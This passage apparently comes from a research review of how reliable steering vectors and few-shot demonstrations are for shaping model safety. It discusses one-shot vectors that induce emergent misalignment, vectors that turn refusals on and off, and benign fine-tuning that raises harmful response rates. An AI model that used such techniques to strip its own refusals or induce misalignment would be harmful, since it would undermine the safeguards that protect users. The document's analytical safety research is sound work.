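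The four vectors also point in quite different directions, with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.22 to 0.37 and a median of 0.27. They clearly have something in common, though, because two random vectors in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. If each vector consists of one shared direction plus an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.27 between two vectors means that each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52, with the shared direction. Averaging all four would raise this to about 0.77. Dunefsky tried averaging after a commenter suggested it, and from a quick look at the answers, the model still seemed misaligned.

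The four training examples were similar, so the direction their vectors share may not represent misalignment in general. A fifth vector, trained on a different kind of prompt and output, had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the others, but Dunefsky's impression from a few answers was that it also caused misalignment.

The post also leaves unclear how much of the difference in direction comes from the examples, because it reports only one vector per example. If two vectors trained on the same example from different starting vectors also had a cosine near 0.3, the low cosines between examples would be due to the seed. Training each vector a few more times with new seeds would test this and take little compute.

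Attempts to produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning (covered in a later section) have mostly used thousands of examples. A commenter who had worked on the original fine-tuning study pointed out that varied training data had been crucial there. The commenter suggested that a fine-tuned model can memorise a narrow set of examples, whereas a single vector cannot. Dunefsky largely agreed, but thought aiming for a set probability might also have helped.

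These results support the claim that a steering vector made from one or a few examples can cause emergent misalignment. Dunefsky chose the training procedure because it seemed to cause emergent misalignment best. Less blatant examples did not seem to work.

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, come closer to the typical case. They tried to stop a model that describes images from mentioning objects that aren't there. Without steering, 53.0% of its descriptions mentioned at least one such object. Training a separate vector for every image reduced this to 47.8%. Training a vector on one randomly selected image and applying it to 500 others reduced it to 51.4% ± 3.11.

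If the ± is a standard deviation over different choices of image, about three in ten random images would give a vector that does nothing or makes the problem worse, although Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Their own method trains on the question whose sampled answers vary most in quality rather than a random one, a rule they took from Gao and colleagues' work on entropy minimisation.

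### How quickly an average settles

Averaging has no starting vector, so the pairs alone determine the result. In the convergence test described earlier, Braun measured how much the result would change with other pairs. For most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair reference. He did not test fewer than ten pairs, but a simple model gives an idea of what would happen with so few.

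Suppose the activation difference from pair $i$ is $\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible pairs and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent noise with mean zero. Let $t$ be the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of $\mu$. Averaging $n$ pairs leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by $n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise with no preferred direction is almost perpendicular to $\mu$, so by Pythagoras's theorem the average has length $|\mu|\sqrt{1 + t/n}$. Its cosine with $\mu$ is then

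$$\cos = \frac{|\mu|}{|\mu|\sqrt{1 + t/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t/n}}$$

A cosine of 0.9 at $n = 100$ gives $t \approx 23.5$. The formula then predicts a cosine of about 0.55 with ten pairs and 0.2 with one. Two vectors made from different single pairs would have a cosine with each other of $1/(1+t)$, or about 0.04.

The real values are probably a little lower, because Braun's subsets overlapped with the reference. If the reference uses $N$ pairs and the subset is part of it, the expected cosine between them is

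$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + t/N}{1 + t/n}}$$

With $N = 500$, a measured cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to $t \approx 31$. The table shows the cosine with $\mu$ that each estimate of $t$ implies. The last column is for another kind of prompt that Braun tested, discussed below.

| Pairs averaged | Ignoring the overlap | Allowing for the overlap | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
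| 10 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Most datasets did better than 0.9 at 100 pairs, so the middle columns are pessimistic for most behaviours but optimistic for the few that converged more slowly.

The noise in a single pair may also do more harm than its cosine suggests. In the multiple-choice format that Braun used, the two halves of a pair differ in the answer letter or word as well as in the behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour so that the difference between "A" and "B" would cancel out over the set. It can't cancel out with only one pair, so if the behaviour is answer B, the vector will push the model towards the letter B as well as the behaviour.

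Braun's instruction prompts avoid this. They ask the model either to show the behaviour or not to, and he recorded the activations before any answer. With these prompts, vectors from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets. Some of this stability is probably misleading, because Braun prepared the instructions separately for each dataset and apparently reused them across its pairs. Any quirk in the wording would then be present in every difference and remain after averaging, just as a single refusal affects every run of an experiment that varies only the seed.

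The same model helps explain the link between the number of pairs and the best steering strength. With $t = 23.5$, the vector from one pair is about five times as long as $\mu$. Adding it at full length gives the whole intended push plus a much larger push in irrelevant directions. Shortening it to the length of $\mu$ leaves only a fifth of the intended push. This fits the result mentioned earlier that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, although *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) shows it for only one persona, a vegan.

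The datasets whose vectors converged fastest in Braun's test were generally the ones he could steer most effectively. He also found that steering worked better where the positive and negative examples were further apart relative to their spread. Bas and Novak, however, found no relationship across 50 behaviours between the separation of the two groups and the success of steering (correlation −0.045). They did not divide the separation by the spread, so the two results are compatible if steering depends on that ratio. They also scored free-form answers instead of multiple-choice ones, which could matter just as much.

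### Redrawing the examples

Cosines describe the vector, so directly testing how the choice of examples affects behaviour requires redrawing the examples and measuring behaviour. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) did this in *Genesis Steering* for vectors that turn refusals on and off in two models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for 128 requests that call for a refusal and for 128 that call for an answer, then took the difference. Their steerability score is the share of test prompts on which a vector could reverse the model's usual response, weighting inducing and removing refusals equally.

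Across ten random draws of examples from a pool of seven safety datasets, steering vectors scored between 0.949 and 0.981 on Tülu-3-8B and between 0.929 and 0.965 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The choice of dataset mattered far more. Vectors built from the same number of examples from a single dataset scored between 0.730 and 0.990 on Tülu and between 0.667 and 0.960 on Llama. Bodin and colleagues made only one draw from each dataset, but scores varied so little across draws from the combined pool that chance is unlikely to explain the 0.26 gap between datasets on Tülu.

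A set of 256 examples can also give poor results. Bodin and colleagues also used several scoring rules to select examples that resembled a model's training data. On Tülu, the selected sets scored between 0.974 and 0.979, within the range of the random draws. On Llama, one rule's top 128 examples of each type scored only 0.489, although random draws from the same pool had all exceeded 0.92. Random draws keep the variety of the pool, while a selection rule can favour examples that share an irrelevant feature, which averaging does not remove.

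The steerability score probably understates the variation between random draws. A vector counts as successful on a prompt if it works at any of the strengths tested, up to 12 for some prompts. A vector that works at strength 2 therefore scores the same as one that needs strength 11, but the second may be much less useful in practice, where the developer has to fix one strength for all prompts.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds its vectors from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Redrawing the contrasting examples under two seeds on Gemma-2-2B gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The vectors reduced toxicity by 0.175 ± 0.011 and sycophancy by 0.073 ± 0.003. The links the method selected between features were less stable, with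 an overlap of 77% for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. Two draws are too few to estimate a spread, but the agreement between them is consistent with the results from Bodin and colleagues.

Neither study repeats its experiment with different single examples. The convergence formula suggests that results would vary much more with only one example. Shi and colleagues' variation of ±3.11 points, against an average improvement of 1.6, suggests the same for trained vectors.

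### When steering fails or backfires

Even a stable steering vector can work on some inputs and not on others. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 40 datasets and two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each test question, they measured how the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour changed as they increased the steering strength. Steering barely affected some behaviours. In several datasets, it shifted the preference in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

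A useless vector would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so that figure alone does not show a true reversal. But in some datasets the questions formed two separate clusters, one of which moved the wrong way, and this is harder to explain as noise.

The answer format explains part of the problem. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training pairs, but the vector for one behaviour still worked better when the matching answer was A, and the vector for another when it was B. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". These biases accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others. More pairs would probably not have helped, since most of the vectors already used about 400.

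Braun found much the same with seven ways of phrasing the training prompts. Depending on the phrasing, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

Such variation makes small tests of a steering vector risky. Suppose a vector moves 35% of inputs the wrong way. A researcher who tries it on five random prompts has about a one-in-four chance of seeing it fail on most of them, and may wrongly blame the example used to make it.

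Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report a similar pattern in newer models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer it to mention the hint in its reasoning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma-3 12B started mentioning the professor on 29% of questions when steered and stopped on 3%, a net gain of 26 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it started on 22% and stopped on 16%, so the net gain was 6 points even though its behavior changed on more than a third of the questions. The model answered at temperature zero, so sampling did not cause these changes. But any disturbance early in a long chain of reasoning can change what follows, so some of the changes may have little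 to do with the vector's direction.

Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors on one type of hint or set of questions and tested them on another. A vector's effect depended mainly on the setting they tested it in. It correlated strongly with the effect of a vector built for that setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with the same vector's effect in the setting it was built on (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are somewhat inflated by shared noise, because the researchers measured both effects on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions instead, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the remaining gap from a perfect correlation to the smaller samples.

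If this holds more widely, looking for better examples will often help less than choosing a behaviour and a setting in which steering can work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes a way to check this in advance. A language model's final step multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix to score each possible next token. Billa applied that step to the activations at earlier layers and measured how often the correct token scored highest. Across 24 simple concepts, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a chosen continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while steering on whether a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01.

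According to Billa, the concept is sometimes present in the activations in a form that the output step can't yet decode. Adding an averaged vector then has no effect, and using more examples to make the vector more accurate wouldn't help. The tests used single-token answers from fairly small models, so the method may not carry over to traits such as honesty, which show up over whole paragraphs.

### Different directions, similar effects

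Dunefsky's four vectors all caused misalignment, even though the cosine similarities between them were low. Other researchers have found similar cases. Braun's seven prompt types steered about equally well on average, but the cosine similarities between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The prompt types also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

The mathematics allows for this. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of some measure of behaviour with respect to the activations on input $x$. For a small vector $v$, steering changes the measure by about $g(x) \cdot v$. Two vectors have the same average effect if they have the same product with the average gradient $\bar{g}$:

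$$\bar{g} \cdot v_1 = \bar{g} \cdot v_2$$

This is only one condition on vectors with thousands of dimensions, so they can differ in every direction perpendicular to $\bar{g}$, and the cosine between them can take almost any value.

Vectors with the same average effect can still act differently on individual inputs, because $g(x)$ changes from one input to the next. Braun's results fit this well. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation in steering success across datasets was above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and one prompt type correlated negatively with many of the others.

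Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger argument, which concerns the model's whole output. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v$$

and adding $v_0$ to a steering vector makes no difference to the output. The possible values of $v_0$ form what mathematicians call the null space of $J(x)$.

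The argument is correct but needs two qualifications. A model has many more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so $J(x)$ need not have an exact null space, and there may only be directions that have very little effect. $J(x)$ also depends on the input, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt can affect another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. They also compared each averaged vector with one built by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their trait scores never differed by more than about a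 quarter of a standard deviation.

That comparison is less convincing than it looks. A principal component has no natural sign, so unless the researchers oriented each one by its effect, about half should have steered in the opposite direction. The small differences in all ten cases might mean that neither vector did much, because similar behavior shows that two vectors have the same effect only if both steered models clearly differ from the unsteered model.

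The same caution applies to the most extreme cosines that Nguyen and colleagues report. Cosines between vectors trained by gradient descent and vectors computed by averaging were at most 0.04 in size on all three models. (The trained vectors used about 283 target texts each, so they are not one-shot.) On MMLU, all four methods raised mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 points in Gemma-3 12B, which is strong evidence that the methods work about equally well. But they measured the cosines on GPQA, where the averaged vector's gain was only 6 points, with a 90% interval of ±9. In the two smaller models, steering had little reliable effect of any kind. The same cosines for the MMLU vectors would be a better test.

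An averaged vector can also combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) used a small sparse autoencoder to break the differences between activations on unsafe and safe answers into components. The vector meant to represent unsafe answers included components related to rejecting requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour. If the vectors from two sets of examples share the component that drives the tested behaviour but differ in the others, they will have a low cosine similarity and similar scores on that test, but their side effects may be quite different.

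### Using cosine as a stability test

A low cosine between vectors from two draws of examples shows that the direction depends on which examples were drawn. The two vectors may still have similar effects on behaviour, because the cosine weights every dimension equally, while some dimensions affect the model's output more than others. Cosines between vectors made with different recipes are even harder to interpret. Braun's lowest cosines were between vectors recorded before an answer token and vectors recorded after one, where the model is performing a different task.

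A high cosine is more informative, but only about the choices that the researcher varied. If all the pairs use the same instruction, a cosine of 0.95 does not show how much another instruction would have changed the vector. Even at a cosine of 0.9, two vectors of equal length differ by a vector 0.45 times as long as either, and the effect of that difference depends on whether the model is sensitive to its direction.

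*CircuitSteer* may provide an example. Its toxicity vectors from two seeds had a cosine of 0.90 and reduced toxicity by similar amounts. But the measure of how much they disturbed the model's ordinary text had a wider spread, at 1.095 ± 0.124, than it did for the sycophancy vectors, at 1.065 ± 0.018, whose cosine was 0.97. With only two seeds, this difference could be due to chance.

To test whether the choice of example matters, a researcher can apply the vectors to the same inputs, at strengths that give the same average effect, and compare the changes input by input. Cosines between the vectors take less compute and are useful for deciding when to stop adding pairs. But vectors made from one example are expected to have low cosines, so only the behavioural comparison can show whether their differences in direction change what the model does.

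## Demonstrations placed in the prompt

Demonstrations change only the prompt, but they can still have a large effect, especially on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may repeat it, invent more questions or give a poorly organised answer. Three well-chosen demonstrations can prevent most of these problems.

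### The URIAL prompt

The best-known prompt of this kind, URIAL, comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first compared base models with the chat models built from them by checking how highly the base model ranked each token in the chat model's answers. For Llama-2-7B, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly near the start of an answer and in matters of style, such as greetings, apologies and words like "However". Lin and colleagues inferred that tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, which a prompt might also supply.

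URIAL consists of general instructions, called a system prompt, and three demonstrations, which together take up 1,011 tokens. The questions in the demonstrations are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession lawfully, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, and the answer to the torture question is a refusal followed by better ways to deal with the theft.

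Lin and colleagues tested the URIAL prompt on 800 ordinary questions and 200 harmful ones, with OpenAI models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The prompt raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, compared with 5.00 for the chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.92 with the prompt, slightly above its tuned version's 4.75.

Lin and colleagues used temperature zero, so their results don't vary with a training seed or with sampling. The decoding settings still matter. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a newer Mistral-7B base model on the first part of each question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored from 1 to 10. With URIAL's decoding settings, which choose the most likely token at each step and penalise repetition, the model scored 7.00 with the URIAL prompt and 6.61 without it. Much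 of the apparent effect of the demonstrations can therefore come from these settings.

Lin and colleagues call URIAL robust to the choice of demonstrations, but they tried only one other set of three, on one model. That set scored 4.64 on average, compared with 4.63 for the original. Later papers also use the name URIAL for different sets. Zhao and colleagues print a version that replaces the detective and torture questions with a school mathematics problem and a question about deep-frying a turkey, so it contains no refusal.

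### Early work on order and calibration

Research on the order of demonstrations began with classification. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models the same four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders produced over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another.

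*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) traced part of the instability to biases towards certain labels, such as those that appear most often in the prompt or closest to its end. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues summarise its finding as a change of tens of percentage points in GPT-3's accuracy from order alone. The proposed remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and corrects for it:

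$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{"N/A"})}$$

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive and a review a 60% chance. The correction lowers the review's chance to 39%, so its label changes to negative. Lu and colleagues found that calibration made GPT-2 much more accurate, but its accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples. According to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, calibration can also fail on tasks with several sentences if the estimate of the bias is inaccurate. Calibration also needs a short list of possible labels, which a safety test with free-form answers doesn't have.

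### How one demonstration can determine the safety score

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) kept URIAL's questions but replaced all three answers with ones written by GPT-4. Their version includes the torture question. They tested Llama 2 base models on 100 harmful questions at temperature zero, with GPT-4o as the judge, and used the same system prompt and format throughout. The table gives the safety scores.

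| Model | URIAL's answers | GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers plus a refusal sentence | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.97 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 3.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.95 | 3.84 | 4.36 | 3.78 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.43 |

The swap lowered the 13B model's score by 1.11 points to 3.84, almost the same as with no demonstrations. The standard error of the new score is about 0.17, so the choice of test questions is very unlikely to explain the drop. Of the 100 answers, 67 still received the top safety score, but 31 scored 1 or 2, compared with only one when the demonstrations used URIAL's answers.

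Huang and colleagues trace the drop to the one demonstration with a harmful request, which concerns torture. Both URIAL's answer and GPT-4's begin by sympathising with the user. URIAL's continues, "However, I cannot assist with that request", while GPT-4's explains why revenge is a bad idea and gives advice without explicitly refusing. Adding URIAL's refusal sentence to GPT-4's answer closed 47% of the gap for the 13B model and 26% for the 7B model, so the missing refusal is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4's answer also gives more detailed advice, and the answers to the two harmless questions changed at the same time. Replacing only the answer to the harmful request would show how much of the drop it causes.

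A base model has not been trained to refuse, and this prompt contains only one example of how to respond to a harmful request. With two or more such examples, a weakness in one might matter less. Small differences in wording can also have large effects because the first few words often determine whether an answer is a refusal. Lin and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer, so a base model that has begun to refuse will probably continue much as a chat model would.

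Larger models seem to depend less on the safety demonstration. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B only the system prompt and the renewable-energy demonstration, and it still scored 4.88 for safety. The system prompt's request for harmless answers and its permission to refuse were apparently enough for the larger model.

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that a single demonstration can have a large effect. They compared prompts with three informative answers to prompts with two informative answers and a refusal. The refusal raised the safety score from 2.81 to 4.45 on Llama-2-7B, from 4.13 to 4.89 on Mistral-7B and from 1.79 to 2.69 on OLMo-7B.

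Hua and colleagues also measured the effect of wording. Used one at a time, 20 selected refusals raised an untuned model's safety score by an average of 1.93 points. After GPT-4o rewrote the same answers to be longer, friendlier and more structured, the average gain was only 0.31. When the answers were rewritten to refuse and then offer useful information, the gain was 2.19. The friendlier style was much less of a disadvantage in the final three-demonstration prompts, where Llama-2-7B scored 4.17 with it and 4.45 with the refusal style. This may be because Hua and colleagues had searched for combinations that worked well.

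Most of the benefit of demonstrations seems to come from their answers in ordinary tasks too. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.95 to 6.83. Removing the answers instead lowered the score to 4.48.

The format of the demonstrations can add to the effect of their answers. When Huang and colleagues replaced URIAL's Markdown headings with ChatML, which marks the start and end of each turn with tags, the 7B model's safety score fell by 0.20 points with URIAL's answers and by 0.75 with GPT-4's. Under ChatML, replacing URIAL's answers with GPT-4's lowered safety by 2.02 points, from 4.77 to 2.75. They conclude that format has little impact, but base this on an average of six scores, only one of which measures safety. Format also mattered in a test without demonstrations. With the system prompt alone and no Markdown,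 the 70B model gave an empty answer to 161 of 200 questions.

### Does reordering matter for alignment?

*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) found no overall effect of order when demonstrations were used to change the cultural values that models express. The test used 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, each with two possible completions, such as whether religion is important or unimportant. Llama-3-8B, already tuned as an assistant, did not consistently give the majority American answer on 117 of them. Choenni and Shutova then added five other survey items to the prompt, each worded similarly to the test item and paired with its majority American answer. This increased the share of matching answers on 73% of the 117 statements, and the figure was the same when the demonstrations were shuffled.

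This doesn't contradict the result from Huang and colleagues, who changed the demonstrations' content, not their order. Choenni and Shutova also found that content mattered, since randomly chosen demonstrations worked less well than similar ones. Their five demonstrations all conveyed American majority views, so removing any one of them would probably matter little, whereas URIAL has only one demonstration of a refusal.

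The shuffling test is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Choenni and Shutova drew ten answers per statement and reshuffled the demonstrations for each draw, so they measured the average effect over many orders. That average can stay at 73% even if some orders work badly. The total can also stay the same when different statements improve. If about 85 of the 117 statements improved in each test, as many as 64 could have improved in one test but not the other.

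Counting any increase as an improvement also includes many increases that are due to chance. If a model gives each answer half the time and the demonstrations do nothing, there is a 41% chance that ten new answers will match the majority more often than the first ten did. However, for most of the statements that improved, 80 to 100% of the mismatched answers disappeared, so the demonstrations clearly affected the answers to many of these statements.

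### Random sets of demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples written with GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, after adjusting for length. Results for the random draws are the mean and spread over three runs, in per cent.

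| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 random | 12.0 ± 0.7 | 8.7 ± 2.7 |
| 3 random | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 11.6 ± 0.6 |
| 10 random | 14.9 ± 0.4 | 15.1 ± 1.9 |
| 50 random | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 0.8 |
| URIAL's 3 | 8.2 | 7.3 |

Random sets of three demonstrations did better than URIAL's hand-written set, so careful selection was unnecessary with a pool this good. The spread across runs did not shrink steadily as the number of demonstrations grew, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it. With one demonstration on Llama, the spread was nearly half the average gain.

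The quality of the pool mattered more than which examples were drawn from it. On MT-Bench, prompts with three random demonstrations from Evol-Instruct, an older dataset, scored below URIAL, while prompts with three from SkillMix matched or beat it. These tests measure how well a model follows instructions, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Safety scores could vary much more between draws, because a random draw from a pool with few refusals would often contain none.

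Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 different SkillMix examples, one at a time, as a fourth demonstration in URIAL. Most improved the MT-Bench score. The best raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61 and Mistral from 7.00 to 7.52, but they had selected it using the same 80 questions that produced these scores. On AlpacaEval's new questions, the selected example raised Llama's result from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

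### Newer and already tuned models

Most people now use models already trained as assistants, and demonstrations can make these models perform worse. URIAL lowered the MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of diagnosis in uncommon medical cases, found that five demonstrations lowered accuracy in every open model tested and in both frontier models. The demonstrations gave answers without reasoning, which probably led models that normally reason at length to answer too quickly. Demonstrations that include reasoning might have worked better, but the study did not test them.

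The order of demonstrations can matter more when they include reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, results varied less between orders on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks.

In the results from Li and colleagues, the effect of demonstration order also varied widely by task, even within a single model. Across orderings, GPT-5 nano's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points on a 14-class topic task and 1.0 point on school mathematics. For Gemma-3-27B, the standard deviation was 0.5 points on the topic task and 5.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. A prompt's stability on one task may therefore not carry over to another. None of these three studies measured refusals.

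### Reducing the variation

Restyling means rewriting the answers so that they share features known to work. Hua and colleagues ranked candidate demonstrations by their effect on an untuned model, had GPT-4o rewrite the best 20 informative answers and the best 20 refusals, and searched for good combinations of three. When they started from 40 random candidates instead, the best mixed set improved safety by 2.23 points and the average of all six scores by 1.43, compared with 2.24 and 1.53 for the ranked candidates. Rewriting and searching may make the original choice of examples less important, although they tested only one random pool.

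Testing all the rewritten and original versions on the 50 validation questions would require about 11,000 answers, each scored by GPT-4o, before the search begins. The final prompt scored slightly better on average than hand-written URIAL on Llama-2-7B (4.16 against 4.15) and Mistral-7B (4.60 against 4.50), and slightly worse on OLMo-7B.

Retrieval selects the demonstrations most similar to each new question. This removes the random draw, but the results still depend on the pool of examples. Choenni and Shutova found that retrieval worked better than random selection. In a test by Lin and colleagues, however, retrieval from 800,000 examples gave Llama-2-7B a safety score of only 2.17, compared with 4.29 for URIAL. One likely reason is that general instruction data contains few good refusals. Retrieval also slows every answer, because the model has to process new demonstrations each time instead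 of reusing stored computations for a fixed prompt.

A researcher can also search for a good order for the demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders on classification tasks was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order found. Open-ended tasks needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 labelled questions were enough to compare the orders, so a search requires roughly 4,000 to 25,000 model answers. The chosen order is useful only for the task it was chosen on. On average, the best order for one mathematics test did no better on another test than a random order did.

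Averaging over orders avoids the search, but using five orders requires running the model five times on every question. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions, where the researcher can average the probabilities of the options. Free-form answers can't be averaged this way, though a researcher could count how many of the five are refusals. *Exploring Order Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that splits a prompt with $n$ demonstrations into $n$ parallel prompts with one each, which leaves no order to vary. With URIAL, however, only one of the three prompts would then contain the refusal. Neither method reduces variation from the choice of demonstrations.

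Adding a second safety demonstration takes less work than any of these searches. Lin and colleagues added five demonstrations to URIAL, including a new safety example, for a total of eight. This doubled the prompt to 2,026 tokens. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while its scores for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement all fell slightly. The other four additions covered mathematics, coding, poetry and procedures, so the safety example probably accounts for most of the gain in safety, but confirming this would require testing it without the others.

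## How much a new training seed or a repeated test changes a safety score

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it has no training seed. Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models, which may get different safety scores. The best measurements of this effect come from fine-tuning on thousands of examples, so they may not apply directly to interventions that use one or ten.

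### Five seeds for each recipe

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with LoRA. It used two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each. Each combination of model and dataset was trained under five seeds and saved after each of five epochs, which gave 100 fine-tuned versions. Each version was tested on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test with ten requests in each of 44 categories. A judge model running at temperature zero classified each response by whether it fulfilled the request.

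This design allows three measurements. First, Fraser and colleagues tested one model five times at temperature 0.7, so only decoding randomness could change the score. Scores varied more between tests for fine-tuned models than for the original models, enough that a lucky or unlucky test could affect a researcher's conclusions. Second, they compared the five seeds at temperature zero, where nearly all the variation should come from training. Third, they compared the five seeds at temperature 0.7, where the variation comes from both training and decoding.

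The widest gap between seeds was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the harmful response rate ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. At rates like these, decoding randomness has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22 / 440}$, or 2.0 percentage points. The highest and lowest of five normally distributed results are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, so decoding randomness alone would typically produce a gap of 4.6 points or less. A nine-point gap suggests a total standard deviation of about 3.9 points, which would imply a seed effect with a standard deviation of about 3.3. But this was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so the usual seed effect is probably smaller.

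Some of the paper's conclusions would have been the same with a single seed. Fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate substantially in every case. Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, and the rate was much lower than with the datasets' answers. The content of the examples therefore mattered much more than the seed.

The effect of temperature is less certain. Llama's average rate was always higher at 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a test with one seed could have shown the opposite. A single seed may also give a misleading result for the number of epochs. Earlier studies disagreed about whether longer training makes a model more or less harmful, and one reported only a small decrease. Averaged over five seeds, the rate rose or stayed level with longer training.

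The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions without that training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all, though that would not explain the differences between seeds.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca under five seeds. Its average rate fell instead of rising, possibly because OpenAI adds safety measures, and it again varied widely between seeds. Each Alpaca run cost $17.42. A Dolly run cost $37.95, so they did not repeat it under other seeds.

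### A single trained model

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* gives a similar estimate, with a median gap of 5 points between three seeds. If that gap is the difference between the highest and lowest results, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points. The paper used larger models, 1,600 training examples and answers generated at temperature zero. It counted a model's refusals as weakened if the harmful response rate rose by at least 10 points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds met that threshold and others did not. If the seed also determined which 1,600 examples the model saw, these figures include the effect of the choice of examples.

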